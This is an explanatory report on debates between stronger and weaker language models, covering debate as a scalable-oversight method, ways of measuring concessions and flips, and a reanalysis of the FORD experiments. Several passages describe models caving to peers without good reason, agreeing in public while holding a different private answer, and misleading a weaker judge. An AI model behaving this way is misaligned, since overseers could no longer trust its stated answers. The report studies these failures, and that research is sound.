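# Compromise and capitulation in debates between stronger and weaker language models

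## Two kinds of debate between language models

In a debate between language models, two or more models answer the same question, read one another's arguments and reply to them. Researchers run these debates either to get better answers from a group of models or to help a person or a weaker model judge answers they could not check alone. A model that disagrees with its opponent at the start often ends up adopting the opponent's answer, and which model does so depends a good deal on how capable each one is.

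*Examining Inter-Consistency of Large Language Models Collaboration* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a short example. Someone finds an old yearbook while cleaning, and by the end of the day has cleaned nothing. Two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and the text-completion model Davinci-003, had to pick the more likely cause: (A) the person got lost in fond memories, or (B) the person kept looking through things for more discoveries. ChatGPT chose A and Davinci-003 chose B. ChatGPT argued that people commonly lose track of time over a yearbook and neglect their cleaning, and that B was less likely. Davinci-003 answered "I think you are right" and then repeated ChatGPT's sentence almost word for word.

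Xiong and colleagues present this as a success in which one model supplied something the other had overlooked. That reading is open to doubt, because ChatGPT's reply added little to its opening argument and Davinci-003 gave no reason of its own for dropping B. Davinci-003 was also not clearly the weaker model. Answering alone, it averaged 79.3 percent across seven sets of commonsense questions, while ChatGPT averaged 79.2 percent.

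Such a change of answer means different things in different kinds of debate. In open-answer debate, each model starts from its own answer and may change it, as Davinci-003 did. In assigned-side debate, the experimenters tell each model which answer to defend, and a judge (a person or another model) picks the winner. Both are called debate, which causes some confusion. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) traces debate before a judge to research on supervising AI systems, and notes that the more recent, collaborative practice is sometimes called multi-agent deliberation.

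### Open-answer debate

A widely used procedure comes from Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In the first round, each model answers the question independently and gives its reasoning. In every later round, each model receives the question again, along with its own last response and those of all the other models, and writes a new response. The prompt that Wynn and colleagues reused from this paper asks the model to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine its own solution and theirs, and give an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds (two, in their experiments), the majority answer becomes the group's answer.

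One of their arithmetic problems shows how a round can go. The task is to find the number of guests at which two party venues cost the same. One venue costs a flat $200, plus $5 per guest for food, and the other costs $25 per guest, food included. The answer is 10, because 200 + 5n = 25n when n = 10. Suppose two of three models get this right, while the third leaves out the food, divides 200 by 25 and answers 8. In the next round, the third model reads two solutions that include the $5. It can find its mistake by comparing them with its own working, which would be a good reason to switch to 10.

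However, the procedure does not check the reason. If two models had left out the food and only one had included it, the model that included it would have received the same invitation to update its answer. Switching to 8 would then have replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one and made the vote unanimous.

Open-answer debate lets models change their positions, and in some versions the goal is to agree. Xiong and colleagues told each debater that the other's opinion was not always true, and that it could use that opinion to revise or defend its own choice. The debate stopped when the two models agreed or the rounds ran out, and the experimenters tracked how quickly disagreement fell from round to round.

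Du and colleagues reported that debate improved accuracy on reasoning tasks, but it is less clear how much of such a gain comes from the exchange of arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues (2023) that debate did no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

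### Human feedback and scalable oversight

Assigned-side debate was proposed to address a problem with training language models from human feedback. In this training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, even if they couldn't produce the answer themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person can recognise without being able to control the robot. But a long proof or a large piece of software may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, and the training then rewards answers that only look right.

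Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Debate is one candidate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it alongside giving the weaker overseer more computing resources, but cautions that such techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. Debate is also still mostly a research proposal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

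### Debate before a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed that a second AI system should look for flaws that a person would miss. In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that trains by playing against a copy of itself should learn that honesty is the winning strategy.

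"AI Safety via Debate" uses the sample question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

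Suppose Alice had changed her proposal to Hawaii instead of mentioning the passport. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and an agent that switches its argument has admitted defeat. They concede that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they argue. The rule is meant to keep debates short. The agents follow one line of argument through the many possible points and counterpoints, and the judge has to decide only the last point in that line.

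An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, suggests what a limited judge could settle with the help of a debate. Let H be the judge's verdict on a question q. A judge working alone can settle only questions that a fast calculation can answer. If one agent supplies an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) true?" If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there an x that convinces the judge whatever the opponent says?" Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

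For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many primes there are below some huge number. Alice states the total for the whole range and the total for the lower half, which together imply a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice must then split that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The method depends both on Alice standing by the figures she has already given and on Bob spotting the wrong half every time, which a much weaker Bob could not do.

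Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue like this, so Irving and colleagues ran a small test with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel to the judge, an image classifier. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits; when the agents chose the six pixels, the honest agent won 88.9 percent of the debates. In those debates, the lying agent had to name its false digit in advance and keep to it. Without this rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest agent won 74.4 percent. With four pixels, dropping the rule lowered the honest agent's win rate from 85.2 to 59.7 percent.

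In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no agent has to lie. Most experiments with language models have instead assigned the sides, so that the judge always has a disagreement to examine. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. A prompt assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. In each round, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. The judge was told to trust only those. In the next round, each debater saw what the other had written and tried to show why it was false. After three rounds, the judge read the transcript and picked an answer.

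Kenton and colleagues also tested a variant they call open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway and its opponent takes the other side. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with open-answer debate, since both models still argue for fixed answers in front of a judge.

When a debater drops its assigned answer, the judge hears only one side. The debate then resembles consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, language-model judges chose correctly 76 percent of the time after a debate and 54 percent of the time after a consultancy, where half the consultants argued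 for the wrong answer.

A concession could mislead the judge more than a consultancy does, because both debaters, who know more than the judge, then support the same answer. A concession helps the judge if the debater with the wrong answer makes it, but a judge who needed the debate often cannot tell which debater was wrong.

### Two capability gaps

Differences in ability matter both between the two debaters and between the debaters and the judge. Open-answer debate needs no judge, so the only gap is usually the one between the debaters. Assigned-side debate assumes that the debaters are more able or better informed than the judge, who otherwise would not need them. Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters would be about equally strong.

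Experimenters have given debaters an advantage over the judge in different ways. Khan and colleagues withheld the story from the judge. Kenton and colleagues did this for some tasks, but for others, including mathematics and logic, they showed everyone the same question and used less capable models as judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges included the much smaller Gemma 7B. The two methods may not be interchangeable, because a judge who has not read a story can probably follow an argument about it once the debaters present the relevant passage, whereas a judge who is bad at mathematics may fail to follow the argument at all. Irving made a similar point to Quanta Magazine in *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, saying that debaters have to be better than the judge, but that what "better" means will depend on the task.

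"Stronger" can also be measured in more than one way. The most direct measure is accuracy when each model answers the same questions alone. The gap between two models can vary widely by subject. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 95.2 percent and ChatGPT 80.7 percent on questions about everyday physical tasks, a difference of more than 14 points, but they were only about 4 points apart on questions of cause and effect. A looser measure is a model's scores on public benchmarks such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Because the gap can vary so much by subject, a general ranking is only a rough guide to which model is more likely to answer a particular question correctly.

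Win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, measures persuasiveness. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues made each pair of debaters swap sides and took the average. From the results of many pairings they calculated Elo ratings, a scale of skill borrowed from chess, on which the expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

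1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of debates, and a lead of 400 points to about 91 percent. Calculating a win rate requires no answer key, which makes it usable on questions that nobody can check. For the same reason, a high win rate alone does not show that a debater was right.

When one debater is stronger than the other, two practical questions arise. The first is which model changes its position, and whether the argument it has just read justifies the change. The second arises when a judge depends on the models to expose each other's errors, and is whether the judge can still rely on the result.

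## What counts as giving way, and how it is measured

A model concedes when it ends the debate with its opponent's initial answer instead of its own, for whatever reason. Xiong and colleagues call this a compromise, although the models do not settle on an answer between the two.

A capitulation is a concession that the opponent's argument did not warrant. A justified revision is a change of answer that the opponent's argument or evidence did warrant. It will usually be a concession, but an argument can also lead a model to a third answer that neither side had proposed. Both terms depend on the quality of the argument, while helpful and harmful flips are defined by the answer key. A helpful flip is a change from an incorrect answer to a correct one, and a harmful flip is the reverse. Good arguments probably favour correct answers more often than not, so most justified revisions should be helpful,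 but some may be harmful, and some capitulations may be helpful.

### Hard cases

If a weaker model adopts a stronger model's answer after reading a correct proof of it, the revision is justified, however large the gap in ability. Even a model that responds only to good arguments will concede most of the time to a much better opponent, so frequent concessions are not in themselves a sign of capitulation.

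The case is less clear if the weaker model cannot follow the proof. In the problem of the two party venues, a model that forgot to include the food can check the correction itself. If it is given ten pages of algebra, it may accept the result because the pages look competent. The proof still justifies the change, but the model might have accepted an equally long proof with a mistake in it. One transcript cannot show whether it would have, so an experimenter would also have to give the model flawed proofs and count how many it rejects.

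A model can also accept a correct answer for a bad reason. Suppose the opponent writes that the number of guests must be 10 because exercises of this kind usually have round answers. A model that switches from 8 to 10 on this basis has capitulated, even though the flip is helpful. A harmful flip can be reasonable, for example when a model gives up a correct answer because its opponent quotes a normally reliable reference book that contains a misprint.

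An answer key is not enough to identify either case, so the arguments themselves have to be graded. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used the model DeepSeek-R1 to rate each debater's reasoning from 1 to 4, and counted how often debaters followed opinions rated 3 or 4, whether their own or another's. This comes close to measuring justified revision, but a grader can be persuaded by the same bad argument as the debaters. A debater may also follow a well-rated opinion for some other reason, such as its support from most of the group.

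A model that writes "I agree" and then repeats its old answer has not conceded, because its answer has not changed. A model is harder to classify when it states its opponents' answer while its internal activity still contains the basis for its own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for such cases. A model first completed a statement about, for example, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, the link the model needs to get to Madrid. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou decoded its internal activity into words and checked whether the unstated link ranked among the top 100. They also checked an unrelated place this way.

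Among models that had switched to the peers' answer, the link behind the original answer (Spain, in the example) appeared more often than the unrelated place by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B, and only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. In the first three, the decoding also picked up the link behind the peers' answer (Italy), so a trace of Spain does not show that the model still favoured Madrid. Ni and Zou call the trace a represented premise, not a belief. Such a switch still meets the definition of a concession, because a vote counts only stated answers.

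A model may also change its answer just because it is asked the question again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked models to reconsider their answers without showing them another model's answer, and many changed theirs. In a debate, some of these changes would have matched the opponent's answer. They would count as concessions because the definition doesn't specify a cause, even though the opponent didn't cause them. A raw count of concessions can therefore overstate the opponent's influence.

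### Inter-inconsistency and dominance

The simplest measure is how often the models disagree. Xiong and colleagues define the inter-inconsistency of n models on m questions as

INCON = (1/m) · Σₖ Φ(pₖ¹, …, pₖⁿ),

where pₖⁱ is the answer of model i to question k, and Φ is 1 if at least two of the answers differ and 0 if all are the same. Two models that disagree on 30 of 100 questions have an inter-inconsistency of 30 percent.

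A fall in inconsistency from 30 percent to zero during a debate shows that models changed their answers, but not which ones did so or whether they should have. Two models that make the same mistake count as consistent. Xiong and colleagues send only disagreements to debate, so no model challenges that mistake. The measure is also coarse for larger groups, because one dissenter among five models counts as much as five different answers.

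Dominance shows who gave way. The dominance of model A over model B is

(disagreements in which B concedes) / (all disagreements).

If two models disagree on 30 questions and B concedes on 24 of them, A's dominance is 0.8. B's dominance is 0.2 if A concedes on the other six, and lower if some of those six end in a standoff. The two figures that Xiong and colleagues give for each pair add up to 100 percent, so they include no standoffs.

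Dominance does not depend on which model was right or how the winner prevailed. A model scores 0.8 whether its opponent gave up 24 wrong answers or 24 correct ones, and a debater that only repeats its answer can score as high as one that finds the flaw in its opponent's reasoning.

### Correct and incorrect answers before and after

When the questions have known answers, experimenters can sort each one by whether the answer was correct before the debate and whether it was correct afterwards. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), for example, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 debated 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The table classifies their majority answer to each question.

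| | Correct after debate | Incorrect after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before debate | 146 | 6 | 152 |
| Incorrect before debate | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0 to 75.5 percent, which looks as if almost nothing happened. In fact the debates spoiled six correct answers and repaired five incorrect ones. Three formulas summarise the table:

- harmful flip rate = correct to incorrect / all initially correct = 6/152, or 3.9 percent
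- helpful flip rate = incorrect to correct / all initially incorrect = 5/48, or 10.4 percent
- change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / all questions = (5 − 6)/200, or −0.5 points

The first two measures can mislead because they have different denominators. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports the transitions for ordinary debate on MMLU, its baseline for a rival method. Of all answers, 66.8 percent stayed correct, 14.9 percent went from correct to incorrect, 6.1 percent went from incorrect to correct and 12.2 percent stayed incorrect. The helpful flip rate was therefore 33 percent of initially incorrect answers, and the harmful flip rate was only 18 percent of initially correct ones. Debate still lowered accuracy from 81.7 to 72.9 percent, because many more answers were correct at the start.

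*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) combines the two propensities into the Correction Preference Lift. It is below 1 when a correct answer is more likely to be overturned than an incorrect one is to recover, as in ordinary debate on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Debate can still lower accuracy when the value is above 1. In the MMLU example, the helpful rate is about 1.8 times the harmful one, but because 81.7 percent of answers were correct at the start, it would have to be about 4.5 times as high to keep accuracy from falling.

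The total number of changed answers is even less informative. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at almost the same rate during debates, but panels of Llama lost 8.5 percent of their initially correct majorities, compared with only 2.2 percent for panels of Sonnet. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared a reference model's labels with a debating panel's on three datasets. Where the labels differed, the panel's was correct in 54.3, 50.2 and 29.6 percent of cases.

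Counting only the harmful flips would also be a mistake. Li and colleagues calculated that keeping every panel's initial majority answer in 6,925 debates would have prevented 251 harmful flips, but also 804 helpful ones.

The table doesn't show when individual models change sides but the majority stays the same. Its cell for answers that stayed incorrect also combines models that kept their answer with models that switched to another wrong one. Hao and colleagues classified 960 cases in which a model adopted a peer's answer, and in 316 of them the model switched from one wrong answer to another. Because the table records only answers, it doesn't distinguish capitulation to a correct answer from a justified revision.

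### A benchmark for concessions that ignore the truth

Dominance measures which model gave way, and accuracy measures how often the pair ended up right. A benchmark can connect the two by estimating how accurate a pair would be if concessions were unrelated to which answer was correct. The calculation below is this report's own, not a published result.

Take questions with two options. Let B be the share that both models answer correctly, s the share that only the stronger model answers correctly, and w the share that only the weaker model answers correctly. On the remaining questions both models are wrong and agree, so there is nothing to debate. Suppose that every disagreement ends in a concession, and that the stronger model prevails in a share d of disagreements, regardless of who is right. Then d is its dominance. The pair ends up with the correct answer on all of B, on a share d of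 s, and on a share 1 − d of w:

accuracy = B + d·s + (1 − d)·w.

With B = 60, s = 20, w = 10 and d = 0.8, this gives 60 + 16 + 2 = 78 percent. The stronger model alone would score B + s = 80 percent. If the correct side always prevailed, the pair would score B + s + w = 90 percent.

The benchmark minus the accuracy of the stronger model alone is (1 − d)(w − s), which is −2 points here. If the stronger model is right in more of the disagreements than the weaker one, concessions unrelated to which model is correct can never raise the pair's accuracy above the stronger model's, and the pair matches it only when the stronger model never concedes. For debate to do better, concessions have to favour the correct side more than chance would.

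With the same numbers, dominance is a poor guide to accuracy. A dominance of 0.8 means that the stronger model prevails on 24 of the 30 disagreements. The pair scores 86 percent if those 24 include all 20 on which the stronger model is right, but 74 percent if they include all 10 on which it is wrong. Higher dominance is also not always better for the weaker model or the pair. If the correct side always won, the stronger model's dominance would be 20/30, or about 0.67, so at 0.8 the weaker model gives way too often.

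The benchmark can be applied to existing experiments. Xiong and colleagues report a baseline, Collaboration-Hard, which counts a question as correct only if every model answered it correctly. For a pair of models, this baseline equals B, and subtracting it from the stronger model's accuracy gives s, while subtracting it from the weaker model's accuracy gives w.

A result above the benchmark suggests that concessions tended to go to the correct side, but it does not show that the arguments were responsible. A model might give way whenever its opponent sounds more confident, and confident answers may be correct more often. If the models disagree on only a few dozen questions, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. On questions with more than two options, a debate can also end on a third answer, which the formula does not cover.

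### Reported agreement and the answer a model holds

The measures so far rely on the answers that models state in front of each other, which can be checked by also asking for answers in private. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each model gave a private estimate and a public answer in every round. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, compare each model's public stance with its private answer, because a model can endorse a claim only in public or adopt it only in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) found that the models most ready to align with their counterpart in public also showed the largest gap between their public and off-the-record responses.

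In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) separates agreement from changes of position in more detail. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups contained only GPT-5.6 Terra, some contained three related OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol), and some combined GPT-5.6 Terra with two models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

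Each model first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. On each turn, it replied to another model's message, rated its agreement with that message on a four-level scale, and restated its option and position. The other models saw only the reply. Qian set the tone of each turn with a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to stress-test the other model's position, or no added instruction.

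Tone strongly affected reported agreement. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies under friendly instructions and in 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones. The text of the replies mostly matched the reported level. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the replies without seeing the reported level or the tone instruction, and chose the same level in 81.8 to 92.2 percent of cases. It disagreed more often about the middle of the scale, and graded 19.1 to 27.7 percent of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement.

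Models changed their positions much less. In debates between two models, the models switched options on 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns, and a model's last option matched its first 92.2 to 96.6 percent of the time.

These figures include turns between models that had chosen the same option all along, so they do not measure how often models concede. In one exchange about university education, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling had both rejected the survey's statement from the start. Terra disputed two of Inkling's reasons and still reported strong agreement, but this was not a concession because the two models already had the same answer.

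The closest thing to a concession in these data is a turn on which a model strongly agreed with a message that had pushed back against it. On such turns, models switched options every time in the groups made up of one model or one model family, but only 55 percent of the time in the mixed groups. Each figure comes from 20 turns or fewer. In the other 45 percent, models kept their answers and may have agreed only in words, although the opponent may sometimes have objected to a reason rather than to the chosen option.

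In another test on mixed pairs, Qian privately told one model to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other model's replies leaned towards disagreement in 76.0 percent of cases, up from 25.7 percent, but it changed its option in only 7.7 percent, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction. The opposition weakened Qwen3.8-27B's support for its own earlier reasoning. On a seven-point scale, the model rated its previous position 5.54 after reading the argument and 6.76 after reading neutral filler of about the same length. Inkling's rating barely moved. A measure that records only the chosen option would miss this drop in support.

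Measures such as the Negative Agreement Rate count how often a model abandons a correct position. Qian could not count these harmful flips because survey opinions have no correct answers. The distinction between capitulation and justified revision still applies. In one debate, a model switched options after its opponent pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, a point missing from the model's own reasoning.

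## When the weaker model gives way

When two models of clearly different ability disagree, the stronger one usually keeps its answer and the weaker one adopts it. Xiong and colleagues measured this in 2023. Newer models have since replaced the six they used, but their study is still the most detailed account of two unequal models debating alone, because most later experiments used three or more debaters.

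### The FORD experiments

Xiong and colleagues call their procedure FORD, for Formal Debate. First, each model answers every question alone and gives a short explanation. Then the models take turns arguing about the questions on which they disagree. The model that speaks first, called the proponent, reads the opponent's argument and either defends its own answer or accepts the opponent's. If it defends its own, the opponent makes the same choice. This continues for up to six rounds in most pairings. Finally, if the models have agreed on an answer, it becomes the result. Otherwise, each argument in the transcript counts as one vote for the answer it supported.

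The questions came from seven sets of commonsense problems, each containing 500 to 2,290 questions. Four of the debaters were OpenAI models: GPT-4, Davinci-003, ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301, an earlier version of ChatGPT. The other two, LLaMA and Vicuna, were open models with 13 billion parameters each.

Debate improved average accuracy for all three pairs of similarly accurate models. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 each averaged about 79 percent alone and reached 81.63 percent together after debating. ChatGPT and ChatGPT-0301, which rarely disagreed, rose only to 80.05 percent. LLaMA (68.58 percent alone) and Vicuna (66.87) reached 71.84 percent, although they still disagreed on a noticeable share of the questions at the end. When GPT-4 took over the third step and decided each outcome from the transcript, the average for ChatGPT and Davinci-003 rose further to 82.29 percent.

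For the mismatched debates, the experimenters paired ChatGPT with GPT-4, and LLaMA with ChatGPT, on two of the seven datasets, e-CARE and PIQA. Both offer two options per question. e-CARE asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, such as whether, after a light rain, the roots of many plants stay dry or tourists see ripples. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, such as whether to pour boiled butter onto a plate or into a jar.

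All four mismatched debates scored higher than the weaker model alone, but none scored higher than the stronger model alone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together scored 85.96 percent on e-CARE, the same as GPT-4 alone, and 92.71 percent on PIQA, compared with 95.21 for GPT-4 alone. LLaMA and ChatGPT together scored 74.88 percent on e-CARE and 75.84 percent on PIQA, well below ChatGPT's own scores of 81.53 and 80.74.

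### Which model conceded

GPT-4 prevailed over ChatGPT in 92.36 percent of their disagreements on e-CARE and 89.40 percent on PIQA. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 were nearly even, with ChatGPT prevailing in 53.69 and 53.04 percent respectively. Xiong and colleagues conclude from these figures that stronger models are more likely to keep their views and weaker ones to compromise.

LLaMA fits this pattern less well. ChatGPT prevailed in only 60.06 percent of its disagreements with LLaMA on e-CARE and 67.92 percent on PIQA. On e-CARE, the two models were about 15 points apart in accuracy, compared with about 4 for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a wider gap did not make the weaker model give way more often.

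The debates with three models complicate the picture further. ChatGPT spoke first, Davinci-003 second, and either GPT-4 or ChatGPT-0301 last, for up to nine rounds. Their shares of dominance, in percent, were:

| Third debater | Dataset | ChatGPT | Davinci-003 | Third debater's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | e-CARE | 32.64 | 14.02 | 53.35 |
| GPT-4 | PIQA | 23.64 | 16.11 | 60.25 |
| ChatGPT-0301 | e-CARE | 51.23 | 7.24 | 41.53 |
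| ChatGPT-0301 | PIQA | 52.04 | 4.87 | 43.08 |

GPT-4 was still the most dominant debater, but it dominated much less than it had against ChatGPT alone. The group with GPT-4 scored 84.78 percent on e-CARE and 86.02 percent on PIQA, the latter about nine points below GPT-4's own score. The group with ChatGPT-0301 scored 83.79 and 84.06 percent respectively, higher than any of its members scored alone.

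Davinci-003 was competitive with ChatGPT in two-model debates but almost never prevailed once ChatGPT-0301 joined, even though its ability had not changed. The two versions of ChatGPT disagreed on only about 4 percent of e-CARE questions, so Davinci-003 usually faced two opponents with the same answer. The three-model results are not strictly comparable with the two-model results, because dominance is defined for two debaters and it is unclear which model gets credit when two of three start with the winning answer.

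### Did the better answer win?

The previous section's benchmark, which assumes that concessions don't depend on which answer is correct, helps to show whether ChatGPT was right to concede so often. The benchmark column below is a new calculation from the published accuracies and dominance figures, and Xiong and colleagues don't report it. All figures are percentages, except the differences, which are in percentage points.

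| Dataset | Debaters | Benchmark | Actual result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-CARE | ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 80.68 | 83.74 | +3.06 |
| e-CARE | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 85.62 | 85.96 | +0.34 |
| e-CARE | LLaMA and ChatGPT | 75.71 | 74.88 | −0.83 |
| PIQA | ChatGPT and Davinci-003 | 78.93 | 84.60 | +5.67 |
| PIQA | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 93.68 | 92.71 | −0.97 |
| PIQA | LLaMA and ChatGPT | 77.46 | 75.84 | −1.62 |

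In the first row, both models were right on 71.96 percent of the e-CARE questions, only ChatGPT on 9.57 percent, and only Davinci-003 on 7.73 percent. ChatGPT prevailed in 53.69 percent of disagreements, so the benchmark is 71.96 + 0.5369 × 9.57 + 0.4631 × 7.73 = 80.68.

The equal pair, ChatGPT and Davinci-003, beat its benchmark by three and six points, whereas random concessions would typically have produced a gap of about half a point. The correct side won 68 percent of the pair's disagreements on e-CARE and 78 percent on PIQA, compared with the benchmark's expected rate of about 50 percent. The two models therefore conceded at least partly on the merits, or on something that goes along with the merits, such as how confident an argument sounds.

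LLaMA and ChatGPT show no sign of this. The correct side won 52 percent of their disagreements on e-CARE and 51 percent on PIQA. Tossing a coin each time would have worked almost as well. The shortfall on e-CARE could be chance, but the one on PIQA is about three times the typical random error, so there the concessions seem to have leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. (The paper gives LLaMA's own PIQA score as 70.51 in one table and 71.60 in another. The calculation uses the first, and the second would make the shortfall a little larger.)

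The results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 are harder to interpret because ChatGPT conceded more than nine times in ten, leaving few cases that could show good judgment. Even if ChatGPT had stood firm only when it was right, the pair could not have scored above 86.94 percent on e-CARE, and the actual surplus of 0.34 points is small enough to be chance. However, ChatGPT had the correct answer in about a third of its e-CARE disagreements with GPT-4 and prevailed in fewer than 8 percent, so in at least a quarter of them it gave up a correct answer for GPT-4's incorrect one.

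The PIQA figures for this pair are not fully consistent. ChatGPT and GPT-4 disagreed on 17.95 percent of the questions, and ChatGPT won 10.60 percent of those debates, or 1.90 percent of all questions. Even if GPT-4 had been right every time it conceded, the pair would have scored only 1.90 points below GPT-4 alone, but the reported loss is 2.50 points. One of the published numbers may be slightly off, or the two tables may count debates differently. Either way, the shortfall of 0.97 points against the benchmark is not good evidence for any conclusion.

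Unequal models may sometimes concede on the merits. LLaMA and Vicuna were evenly matched only on average. On PIQA they scored 71.60 and 60.45 percent alone, a gap about as wide as the one between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Their debates still reached 72.25 percent, more than would be expected if the models conceded without regard to the truth. The margin is small, and votes rather than concessions settled some of these debates, but the result does not fit a rule that unequal pairs ignore the merits.

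### Speaking order, the prompt and stubbornness

In both mismatched pairs, the weaker model was the proponent, so it was asked first whether it would change its answer. If it did so immediately, the stronger model was never asked. This order could explain some of GPT-4's dominance.

Speaking order is unlikely to explain all of it, because ChatGPT was also the proponent against Davinci-003 and prevailed only slightly more than half the time. Xiong and colleagues reversed the order for the equal pairs and concluded that their findings were not sensitive to it. With Davinci-003 first, the pair's accuracy fell from 84.60 to 84.44 percent on PIQA. On e-CARE it fell to 82.52 percent, from a starting figure that the paper gives as both 83.74 and 84.74. But they did not reverse the order for GPT-4 or LLaMA, where the check mattered most, and for the reversed debates they report accuracy but not dominance.

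Later work shows that speaking order can matter a great deal between unequal models. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) paired Llama-3.1-70B with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. As in FORD, both models first answered alone. The order in which they then presented their answers changed the team's accuracy by 8.7 points, enough to determine whether the team performed like the stronger or the weaker model.

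In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) ran a larger test with ten pairings of a weaker and a stronger model, such as GPT-4o mini with Gemini 3 Flash. Each debate had two copies of the weaker model and one of the stronger, and lasted four rounds. Among disagreements that ended on one of the two models' solo answers, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8 percent of the time when that model spoke first, but only 58.8 percent when it spoke last.

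If speaking first had the same advantage in FORD, the order there would have helped the weaker models, and GPT-4's true dominance over ChatGPT would be greater than 92 percent. However, the two procedures differ in a way that could reverse the effect. In the debates of Xu and colleagues, only the first speaker answers without having read another model's answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed that a later speaker generally adopts the first model's answer, even when it would have given a different one alone. In FORD, both models have answered before the debate starts, so the first speaker is the first to reconsider. Measuring how much the order contributed would require a rerun with GPT-4 as the proponent.

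The wording of the prompt may also have encouraged concessions. Each turn ended with the opponent's question "Do you think I am more reasonable?" and a request for a final answer with a very short explanation. Both debaters received this question, but a model that tends to agree would be more likely to say yes than to rebut an argument in a sentence or two.

Telling a model to be more or less agreeable can change which answer prevails. When Xu and colleagues prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable, the share of disagreements in which its answer prevailed rose by 9.6 percentage points. When they prompted it to be more agreeable, that share fell by 11.1 points. The same instructions had less effect on the weaker models. Making them less agreeable reduced the stronger model's share by 4.8 points, and making them more agreeable raised it by 3.8. Effects of this size are too small to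 explain GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT, but they could explain a good part of ChatGPT's much smaller lead over LLaMA.

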